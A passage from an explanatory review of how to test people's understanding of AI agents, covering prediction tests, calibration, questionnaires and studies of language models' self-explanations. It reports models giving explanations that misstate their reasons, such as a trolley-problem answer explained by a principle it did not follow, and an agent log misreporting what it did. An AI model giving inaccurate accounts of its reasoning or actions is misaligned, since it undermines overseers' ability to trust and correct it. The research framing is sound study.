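The robot's actual plan is in the second row, so a single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make sense of it. But if the person later learns that the torso must also be low, as in the third row, the plan seems to lack a step and the explanation no longer works. A more durable explanation gives two facts, that moving requires a low torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Once the person knows both, learning other true facts about the robot can't make this plan look wrong.

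The example also shows that a person can make sense of a plan without having an accurate mental model of the robot. A person who has received only the smallest correction accepts the plan but doesn't expect the robot to lower its torso. That person may well answer incorrectly when asked whether the robot will fit under a low shelf while carrying the block. An evaluator should therefore test predictions about tasks other than the one explained.

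The method makes demanding assumptions. The agent must have an explicit model, and its plan must be the best one according to that model. The person must believe the corrections, understand their terms, and be able to work out the best plan mentally. The software also needs H, but in practice it has only a reconstruction, Norman's C(M(t)), and a mistake in that reconstruction can lead it to correct the wrong belief. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there may be more than one smallest correction, and that users don't value them equally even when they are equivalent in theory.

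Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea with 27 people, who played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. They worked from an out-of-date map, while the robot had a current one. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best possible or merely one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for corrections to the map. People who asked for corrections mostly judged the routes correctly.

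This evidence is weaker than it appears. "Best possible" was the right answer whenever the corrections were complete enough to prove that the route was the best, so people who always trusted the robot would have scored perfectly on those items. The analysis also included only people who had asked for an explanation, and nobody had to predict a new route. Another part of the study supports the idea better. When 10 participants had to explain routes to a teammate using as little information as possible, most of their explanations matched the smallest correction that the software would have chosen. Another 12 participants, who were not told to limit the information, mostly listed every difference between the maps.

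The robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by taking the route the person expects. In the experiment, these routes had an average cost of 16 units, against 5.5 for the robot's own best routes. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, even though these routes were the best on their own map. They evidently had trouble finding the best route themselves, though the method assumes they can.

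### Studies of language-model agents

Human studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of what such a test would need for agents built on language models. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) asked 16 users of coding agents to predict how three agents would rank on one of the user's own past tasks. A simulated user, based on the recorded session, then worked with each agent for up to three turns. After reading the results without knowing which agent had produced them, 14 of the 16 ranked the agents differently from their prediction, and 10 changed their first choice. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

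The users' expectations were evidently unreliable, but the study doesn't show how wrong they were. The final rankings were also opinions, and people may rank three similar agents differently on a second attempt for no particular reason. Even a user who can predict which agent will do best may not be able to predict what it will do.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could find errors in a web-browsing agent's work by reading its trace, the record of its plans, actions and screenshots. In a first study with 12 people, one participant ordered a pizza and got unwanted side dishes. The participant believed the log, which listed three added items, although only two were in the basket. The researchers then compared three ways to summarise a trace. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's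 process, and often justified accepting a wrong answer by calling the process "reasonable". In a final study of 12 people, a redesigned display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

These results show a limit of sub-goal and goal questions. A person may know exactly what the agent is trying to do at each stage and still not notice that it failed. If the person being tested is a teammate who has to check the agent's work, the evaluator should also ask where execution is likely to go wrong.

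*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compared people's descriptions of software they had built with an agent against the code they submitted. One participant wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", although the code let such users open PDF files. The comparison measures how well people understand the software, and someone can understand it well without being able to predict what the agent will do next time.

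None of these studies asked people to predict a language-model agent's actions over many steps, with and without an explanation. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used a format that would suit such a test, though its agents were simple scripted ones in a grid world. People watched three complete runs of an agent and the beginning of a fourth, then predicted the agent's next five steps.

Some researchers let a language model make the predictions instead. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) explained the behaviour of simulated cars by asking what would have happened if, for example, another car had not been there. A language model that read the explanations predicted a car's goal more accurately, by 23% for explanations from four of the five models they tried. But in tests on text classifiers,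 Poché and colleagues found that a language model could match more than 70% of a classifier's outputs on several datasets without seeing any examples or explanations. High accuracy from such a predictor is therefore weak evidence of what a person would learn from an explanation.

### What carries over to a coding agent

Some of the four questions transfer to coding agents better than others. A next-action question has to be about a kind of action, because nobody can predict the exact text of a command. "Will the agent open the password file within the next 20 steps?" has a definite answer and is relevant to a decision. When a coding agent writes down a plan, its sub-goals are easier to label than those in a game, but the evaluator must check the plan against what the agent then did.

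Testing whether people understand an agent's goals is harder with a coding agent than with a Ms. Pacman agent. The Ms. Pacman researchers set each agent's reward, but a company that buys a coding agent usually doesn't know all the rewards that shaped it. The company can instead give copies of the agent different instructions, such as to fix the fault or merely to make the tests pass, and ask people to tell the copies apart. This tests whether people recognise an instructed goal, not one the agent acquired in training. The goals offered as answers should all sound reasonable, because people may expect good sense from a language model by default. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports such expectations in strategic games.

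Questions about the effect of a change transfer best to agents that act over many steps. The company can save the project's state at some point in a run, add the password file to .gitignore, and let the agent continue from there. It should run the agent from that saved state several times with the change and several times without it.

Policy summaries need a new measure of importance, since a coding agent doesn't normally supply an estimate of long-run reward for each possible command. The company could instead select steps that are hard to undo, or points where repeated runs diverge. Model reconciliation needs more adaptation, because a language model has no explicit list of rules to compare with the programmer's beliefs. The company can still apply its main idea when writing the guide, by finding out which false belief makes the agent's behaviour surprising and correcting that one first.

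The web company could combine these pieces in one session. Each programmer watches three complete runs and the first part of a fourth, which stops shortly before an important step. Half of the programmers have read the guide. They all predict whether the agent will open the password file, what it is working on, and whether the change to .gitignore would make a difference. Some of the runs should stop before a harmless step, or the programmers will soon learn to expect a harmful one whenever a run stops.

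## Why satisfaction, confidence and trust cannot replace a test of understanding

The web company needs recorded runs, saved project states and an agreed answer key before it can test its programmers' predictions. A questionnaire about the guide would be far less work, but it could not replace the test, because people's sense that they understand an agent is unreliable. Explanations made Hong and Roth's participants much more confident but hardly more accurate, and Towers and colleagues found that people's ratings were a poor indicator of which explanation had helped them.

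### What the questionnaires measure

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues has eight statements that people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One is "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Other statements are that the explanation "has sufficient detail", that it "tells me how to use" the system, and that it lets the reader judge when to trust the system. They also recommend a trust questionnaire, which covers whether the system seems predictable and reliable and whether the user is wary of it. They advise giving it several times during a study, because trust changes with experience.

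Such ratings can show how people feel about an explanation, for example that readers found one version incomplete. The evidence that they show more is weak. Hoffman and colleagues had eight students and junior researchers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. (The scale's eight statements give at most 40 points, so this trial must have used a different version.) The bad explanations were sparse, partly irrelevant and partly false, so the raters may have marked them down without noticing the false parts.

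The statement that one understands an agent is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a paper on overconfidence, suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A programmer who agrees that she understands a coding agent may only mean that she knows how to give it a task.

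Trust is an even worse measure of understanding, because a bad explanation can increase it. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people trusted a biased system almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias (cited by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues in a paper discussed below).

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they wrote the explanations.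 People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the same illusion. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online alone. Acting as private lenders, they saw a table of 16 loan requests with the system's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red or blue shading showed how much each detail, such as the number of dependants, had raised or lowered the estimate. After exploring the table, participants wrote down how the system worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

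| Stage | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without shading | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The online group spent less than half as long exploring the table and gave answers that were further from the correct ones, but was more confident in its answers. Writing an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings, while the online group's ratings barely changed until people saw how many questions they had got wrong.

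Part of that last drop is unsurprising, since most people will rate themselves lower after learning that they scored three out of eight. Everyone who answered the prediction questions had already seen the shading, so the study can't show whether the shading helped. It does show a problem with giving people a satisfaction questionnaire just after they have read an explanation, as researchers often do, because both groups rated themselves highest at that point.

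Asking people to write an explanation before they rate their own understanding only partly helps. It did little for people working alone, and Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. A lower rating may therefore reflect general caution rather than a gap the person has noticed in their understanding. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that adding more explanation may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance.

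### A preference that reversed

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared ratings with performance on decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 18 times. In one half of the session, the AI's explanation showed four meals it had classed as similar. In the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

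In the first experiment, 183 people were told the right answer and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
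| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI erred: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People's ranking of the explanations by trust and preference reversed between the two tasks. When people made the decisions themselves, they favoured the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. A company choosing by these ratings would have picked the worse explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

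The accuracy ranking did not reverse, but the prediction task failed to reveal a difference that mattered for decisions. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that such tasks can mislead. This criticism applies only partly to the prediction tests described earlier, because people in this study predicted the AI's answer about the meal the explanation covered, not about a new one.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People who have to predict the AI must work through its explanation, so they prefer the easier kind, while people who make their own decisions can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. When 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, how a study elicits people's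 thoughts can affect which explanation they say they like.

### Ratings across seven kinds of explanation

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and actions. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and nine of its suggestions were right. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none. Afterwards they rated 30 statements about how clear and useful the explanations were, which gave a total score between 30 and 210.

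Explanations that described how the story would have to change for another answer to be right were rated highest, at 177, and bare probabilities for each answer were rated lowest, at 145. But the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, how often they followed the assistant or how much they trusted it. Across participants, the ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust and only 0.15 with accuracy, so they accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in how people ranked on accuracy.

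Silva and colleagues nevertheless suggest that explainability improves performance. Performance could just as well have affected the ratings, because participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, and those who were doing well may have rated the assistant higher. The group without explanations also gave an average of 158 points, more than the group that saw probabilities, although most of the statements were about explanations it had never received. The results provide little evidence about mental models, since participants were told that a different assistant answered each question.

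### First impressions

People's ratings and beliefs can also depend on what they see first. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 110 students who used an AI tool to search 30 cooking videos. The students had to check whether the cooks followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. About half the students saw the tool's strengths first, and the rest saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, such as the video segments the tool had based its answer on.

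Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Explanations didn't significantly change either result. Everyone also predicted whether the tool would find a given activity in each of 12 video frames. They were right 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, but those who had seen explanations were more confident.

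This is an example of anchoring, in which early information has too much influence on later judgements. The effect may be weaker in other tasks. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which a total of 713 people confirmed or corrected the box that a fictitious image classifier had placed around a blurred face. Whether the classifier's errors came mostly early or mostly late had only small and inconsistent effects on the quality of people's corrections, and no detectable effect on how accurate or trustworthy they considered the classifier. They could judge every box by looking at the picture, so first impressions may have mattered less.

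Explanations can also fail to correct a user's early mistake. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied participants who included property professionals estimating the prices of German apartments. They found that explanations led participants to adjust their mental models, but in ways that favoured what they already believed, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. The web company should vary whether programmers first see its agent succeed or fail, and check whether the order affects their answers.

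### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Confidence is more informative when people attach it to a specific prediction. They are well calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure, and about 90% of the time when they say 90%. Suppose the company gives the guide to one group of programmers but not to another. Each group makes 100 predictions about whether the agent will open the password file, and gives the probability that each prediction is right, with 50% meaning a pure guess.

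| Stated confidence | Correct without the guide | Correct with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 of 40 (55%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| 70% | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| 90% | 17 of 20 (85%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| **Average confidence** | 66% | 80% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 67% | 70% |

The simplest measure is:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

The guide raised accuracy by 3 points but confidence by 14, so confidence went from 1 point below accuracy to 10 points above it. Among predictions made with 90% confidence, the number of mistakes rose from 3 to 15. These mistakes matter most, because a programmer who is almost sure that the agent will leave the password file alone will probably not watch the agent.

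Overconfidence on some predictions can cancel out excessive caution on others, so it is worth also calculating the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions at each level:

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here k indexes the confidence levels, n_k is the number of predictions at that level, and N is the total number of predictions. The result is 3 points without the guide and 10 points with it.

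Good calibration doesn't prove understanding either. Somebody who flips a coin for every prediction and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the agent. Measuring overconfidence also requires asking people for percentages. Chromik and colleagues used a scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Such a scale can show whether accuracy rises with confidence, but not how overconfident people are, because it doesn't define how often a "very confident" answer should be right.

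### Understanding, reliance and joint performance

Reliance is how far a person follows the system, and joint performance is the quality of the decisions that the person and the system reach together. Neither measures understanding, because someone who understands nothing can do well by always deferring to an accurate system. The second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows how well this can work:

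| Strategy | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Decide with similar meals | 78% | 63% | 74% |
| Decide with ingredient lists | 81% | 48% | 73% |

The first row is hypothetical, and the last two overall figures are weighted averages of the results for right and wrong recommendations. The overall scores are almost the same, even though the first strategy catches none of the AI's mistakes and the second catches nearly two thirds. Evaluators can detect blind deference by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations.

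The reverse can happen too. In the study by Nourani and colleagues, students who judged the tool's strengths more accurately made more mistakes with it.

Evidence on whether explanations improve the decisions people make with AI is mixed. In the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins sums up the experiments on AI advice in general by saying that it usually improves people's performance, but people with AI still tend to do worse than the AI alone. The meal experiment fits this pattern, as people were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

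The 6-point gain from explanations is statistically significant (p = .02), but only 19 people received recommendations without explanations. The analysis also appears to have treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Silva and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between their seven kinds of explanation and no explanation. The evidence for giving people accurate advice is therefore much stronger than the evidence for explaining that advice.

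### What ratings add

Defenders of self-report can reasonably reply that a prediction test makes people read the explanation, while at work they can ignore it. A guide that greatly improves predictions in a test is useless to a programmer who stops reading after the first paragraph. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an explanation, and recommend using ratings to complement performance measures. Hoffman and colleagues go further and suggest that the most direct test of a whole system may be how readily people adopt it. They cite early medical systems, whose developers added explanations after doctors refused to accept unexplained diagnoses.

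Ratings can also reveal effort and confusion that accuracy scores miss. In the meal prediction task, people were equally accurate with both explanations but found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding (2.94 against 2.79 on a 5-point scale). This small difference might not matter in a ten-minute study, but it could discourage someone who has to read such lists all day. If programmers say the guide lacks detail, a follow-up question may show which page to fix.

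Ratings only indirectly indicate whether people will read something. The company can measure that directly by recording who opens the guide during ordinary work and how long they spend on it. The chatbot study by Brachman and colleagues showed that what people say they want is a poor substitute for such measurements.

A sensible rule is to report both kinds of measure but base any claim about understanding on the predictions alone. The company should report prediction accuracy with and without the guide, then confidence next to accuracy, then the ratings, labelled as satisfaction or trust. It should not combine them into one score, because high satisfaction could offset wrong beliefs about the agent. If programmers like the guide but predict no better with it, the company should change its content. If they predict better with it but dislike it or don't open it, the company should make it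 easier to read and then repeat the prediction test, because the simpler version may have lost the part that helped.

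## Testing what readers learn from a language model's own explanations

A person wrote the web company's guide and can correct it, but programmers will often rely instead on what the coding agent writes about itself, such as a short account of why it opened a file. A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. Self-explanations are probably the most common explanations of AI agents today, because they take almost no effort to produce and anyone can ask for one.

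A self-explanation can improve a reader's mental model only if the text contains information about what the language model will do in other cases and the reader extracts it. Researchers mostly test whether the text contains this information by using predictor models, language models that predict another model's behaviour in place of a person. There is less evidence on whether human readers extract the information, and that evidence is less encouraging.

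### Plausible explanations that predict badly

GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that this is not hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the reader a wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

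Chen and colleagues used this case to introduce the method that most later studies of self-explanations follow. A language model writes new questions related to an explanation, a reader works out which answers the explanation implies, and the researchers compare these with the model's real answers. They calculate two scores:

precision = share of the implied answers that match the model's real answers

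generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implies an answer

On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5's had a precision of about 77% either way. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict its answers.

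These figures don't show how much readers learned, because nobody made predictions without the explanation. The score also leaves out about two in five of the generated questions, those for which the explanation implied no answer, so it has the same weakness as any test that lets people skip items.

### How much self-explanations improve predictions

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison in a study of 18 models, from very small ones to some of the leading models of early 2026. The models made seven sets of yes-or-no decisions. In six sets, the model used a few facts about a person to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Each model explained its answers, and five predictor models then predicted its answers to 7,000 altered cases, first without the explanation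 and then with it.

Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' average accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). The table shows five of the models.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (very small) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
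| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Because the models' answers vary from run to run, Mayne and colleagues also calculated the maximum possible gain for two of them, which is the gain of a predictor that knows the model's usual answers. The maximum was 78% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with 36% from its explanations, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35% from its explanations.

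The averages hide large differences between tasks. The normalised gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30%, which means readers did worse with them than without them.

Some of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes of answer. When the explained model had not changed its answer, predictors without the explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time. With the explanation, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. How much an explanation appears to help therefore depends partly on the errors its reader already makes, and people may not make the same errors as these programs.

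### The trolley case

Among the moral dilemmas was a version of the trolley problem, in which a vehicle will kill one group unless it swerves and kills another. GPT-5.2 received it twice, with the sexes swapped:

| | If the vehicle continues | If it swerves | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Four men die | Four women die | Continue |
| Altered case | Four women die | Four men die | Swerve |

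GPT-5.2 explained that it made its first choice because the numbers of deaths were equal, so it followed a principle of "not taking active measures". Anyone who believes this will predict that the vehicle also continues in the altered case. All five predictors got the altered case wrong. The stated principle is consistent with only the first choice, but a preference for sparing women would fit both. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

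A reader who saw only the first choice, without the explanation, could have suspected either that the model avoids acting or that it spares women. The explanation would have led the reader to choose the first theory, which was wrong. But each model answered each question only once, so the switch might have been chance. Running both versions 20 times would show whether GPT-5.2 reliably lets the men die.

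Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, and found this in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, because it includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway. To measure how often explanations do harm, an evaluator should count the predictions that were right without the explanation and wrong with it.

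When models estimated people's incomes, misleading cases were about 60% more common if the altered person's education differed, but no more common if the person's race, sex or age differed. The misleading cases therefore did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts.

### Which form of explanation helps most

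*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, another paper by Hong and Roth, compared self-explanations with feature attributions. A feature attribution measures which parts of the input most influenced the answer by altering them and checking how the answer changes. In 1,204 pairs of questions, three small open models answered one question about an encyclopedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The researchers turned the attributions into plain sentences, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", so that every explanation was text.

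| Explanation | Rise in exactly correct predictions (percentage points, range over three models) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution, rewritten by a language model to read well | 1.7 to 2.4 |
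| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Good prose evidently didn't help the predictor. Step-by-step reasoning produced a large gain, but much of it may come from information about the passage rather than about the model. For example, one new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning for the original question already included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which nearly gives away the answer. One model's reasoning also helped to predict the others. Llama 3's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models.

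Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the reasoning text did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, and only the explanations were written in response to a request to describe what mattered. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a longer, more detailed record will teach readers more.

### Can people tell which step mattered?

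A programmer who reads an agent's reasoning text will naturally follow it as an argument, in which earlier sentences lead to later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify those links. They took 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 32B had written while solving school arithmetic problems. To find out whether a later sentence depended on an earlier one, they:

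1. deleted the earlier sentence and kept everything else before the later one;
2. had the model write the later sentence again, with its random variation switched off;
3. had another language model rate from 0 to 10 how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning.

A rating of 2 or less meant that the later sentence depended on the deleted one, and a rating of 8 or more meant that it did not. The researchers discarded the cases in between. They also checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the ratings every time.

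Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target sentence if deleted. It also showed how the changed target sentence would begin. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People who used AI more often, already knew about reasoning texts or had a scientific background did no better. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

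People were right 38% of the time on texts by DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% on texts by Qwen 3, which is worse than guessing. Scoring below chance suggests that readers shared a wrong idea of what matters, and their votes support this. On half of the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time. Averaging the opinions of several reviewers would therefore not have solved the problem.

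### Is deleting a sentence a fair test?

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. Readers have to pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model's next sentence starts to discuss what to find first. Many readers would instead choose the sentence in which the model repeats the problem, including the length of a sprint.

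The question was fair in one respect, because the instructions asked people exactly what the researchers had measured. But the answer key doesn't rule out that the model used the sentence about the 60 metres. That number also appears in the original problem, which stayed in place, so deleting the sentence may change nothing even if the model used it.

The test also gives a change of direction the same weight as a change of conclusion. If the model had started with the question of what to find first, it would probably still have reached 540 metres. Because the researchers switched off random variation, a tiny disturbance could also make the model write a different sentence that was almost equally likely.

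Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people can't predict how deleting a sentence will affect the next part of the text. This gap in their mental models matters to anyone who plans to control a model by editing its reasoning. The results are weaker evidence that people misunderstand why the model reached its answer, which is what most readers want to know. A better test of that would change a sentence instead of deleting it, for instance by turning 60 metres into 80, and ask whether the final answer changes. It would also run each version several times and use harder problems in which the reasoning does more than repeat the question.

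### Finding errors in long reasoning texts

The reasoning that people want to check in practice is often much longer than the examples about James's sprints. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) first surveyed nine experienced users, who searched one long piece of reasoning for errors. Several found it too long and wanted a summary. Four could not trace conclusions back to their premises, because the model kept revising its earlier steps. To find errors, some checked the initial plan, some checked the key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was stuck. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues on similar grounds for breaking such reasoning into self-contained steps.

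The researchers then built a tool that draws the steps as a diagram and marks suspected errors, and interviewed 16 people who used it on two texts. One mathematics student traced a wrong answer in a 97-step text to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Participants gave the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They were less happy with the tangled lines between connected steps, and one said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

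These ratings measure satisfaction, and everyone used the tool, so the interviews can't show how much better people did with it than with plain text. In a separate test, the software found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were faulty. A reader who trusts the marks would reject a lot of sound reasoning. The interviews also did not test whether readers could predict what the model would do next time, which takes more than finding every error in a text.

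### Do models know something about themselves that outsiders don't?

If self-explanations help readers predict a model's behavior, this may be because the model has access to facts about its own workings that nobody can get from its answers. Researchers call this privileged access. Or the explanations may help only because they make sensible points about the case, which any capable model could have made.

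Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (a Claude model instead of a GPT-5 model, for example). They used only predictors from outside the family of the model that wrote the explanation. Each family's own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. The advantage held even for the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning text to consult when explaining themselves.

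One case shows where such an advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would resign. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a second employee, who had longer service and more education than the first. All five predictors were right when they had read the explanation from the model whose answer they were predicting, and wrong when they had read the other model's explanation.

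*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no privileged access in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was trained to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and the other model was then trained on the same examples. If a model had privileged access, meaning information about itself beyond what the examples taught, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could. For both Qwen and Llama, the other model did just as well.

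| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to predict | Mostly yes-or-no judgements from a short list of facts | Unexpected behaviour in open-ended replies |
| What they compared | Explanations by the model and by other models | Yes-or-no predictions by the model and by another model |
| What the outsider had to go on | The case itself, on which it gave the same answer | About 24,000 examples of the model's behaviour |
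| Advantage for the model itself | 1.7 to 4.3 points | None found |

The two results are compatible. In the swapping test, the outside model was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the other model's. A model that habitually argues from length of service will probably do so again in the next case, so its explanation can outperform another model's even if it has no access to its own inner workings. An outside model can learn the same habits from thousands of the first model's answers. A decisive test would have such an outsider write the explanations. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why an earlier study found privileged access in the same pair of models on a narrower task, and suggest that the effect may be fragile or need more training data.

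The dispute matters less than it seems for choosing an explanation, because other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit in the swapping test. The web company could therefore include an outside model's explanation as a baseline and prefer the agent's own only if it does better.

### Explanations that help weak readers and mislead strong ones

Karvonen and colleagues also tested written explanations, and here their results differ more sharply from those of Mayne and colleagues. In one of the odd behaviours tested, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Five predictor models of varying strength judged whether edits like this would change the behaviour. The predictors did no better with the tested models'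 ordinary explanations than with the conversation alone.

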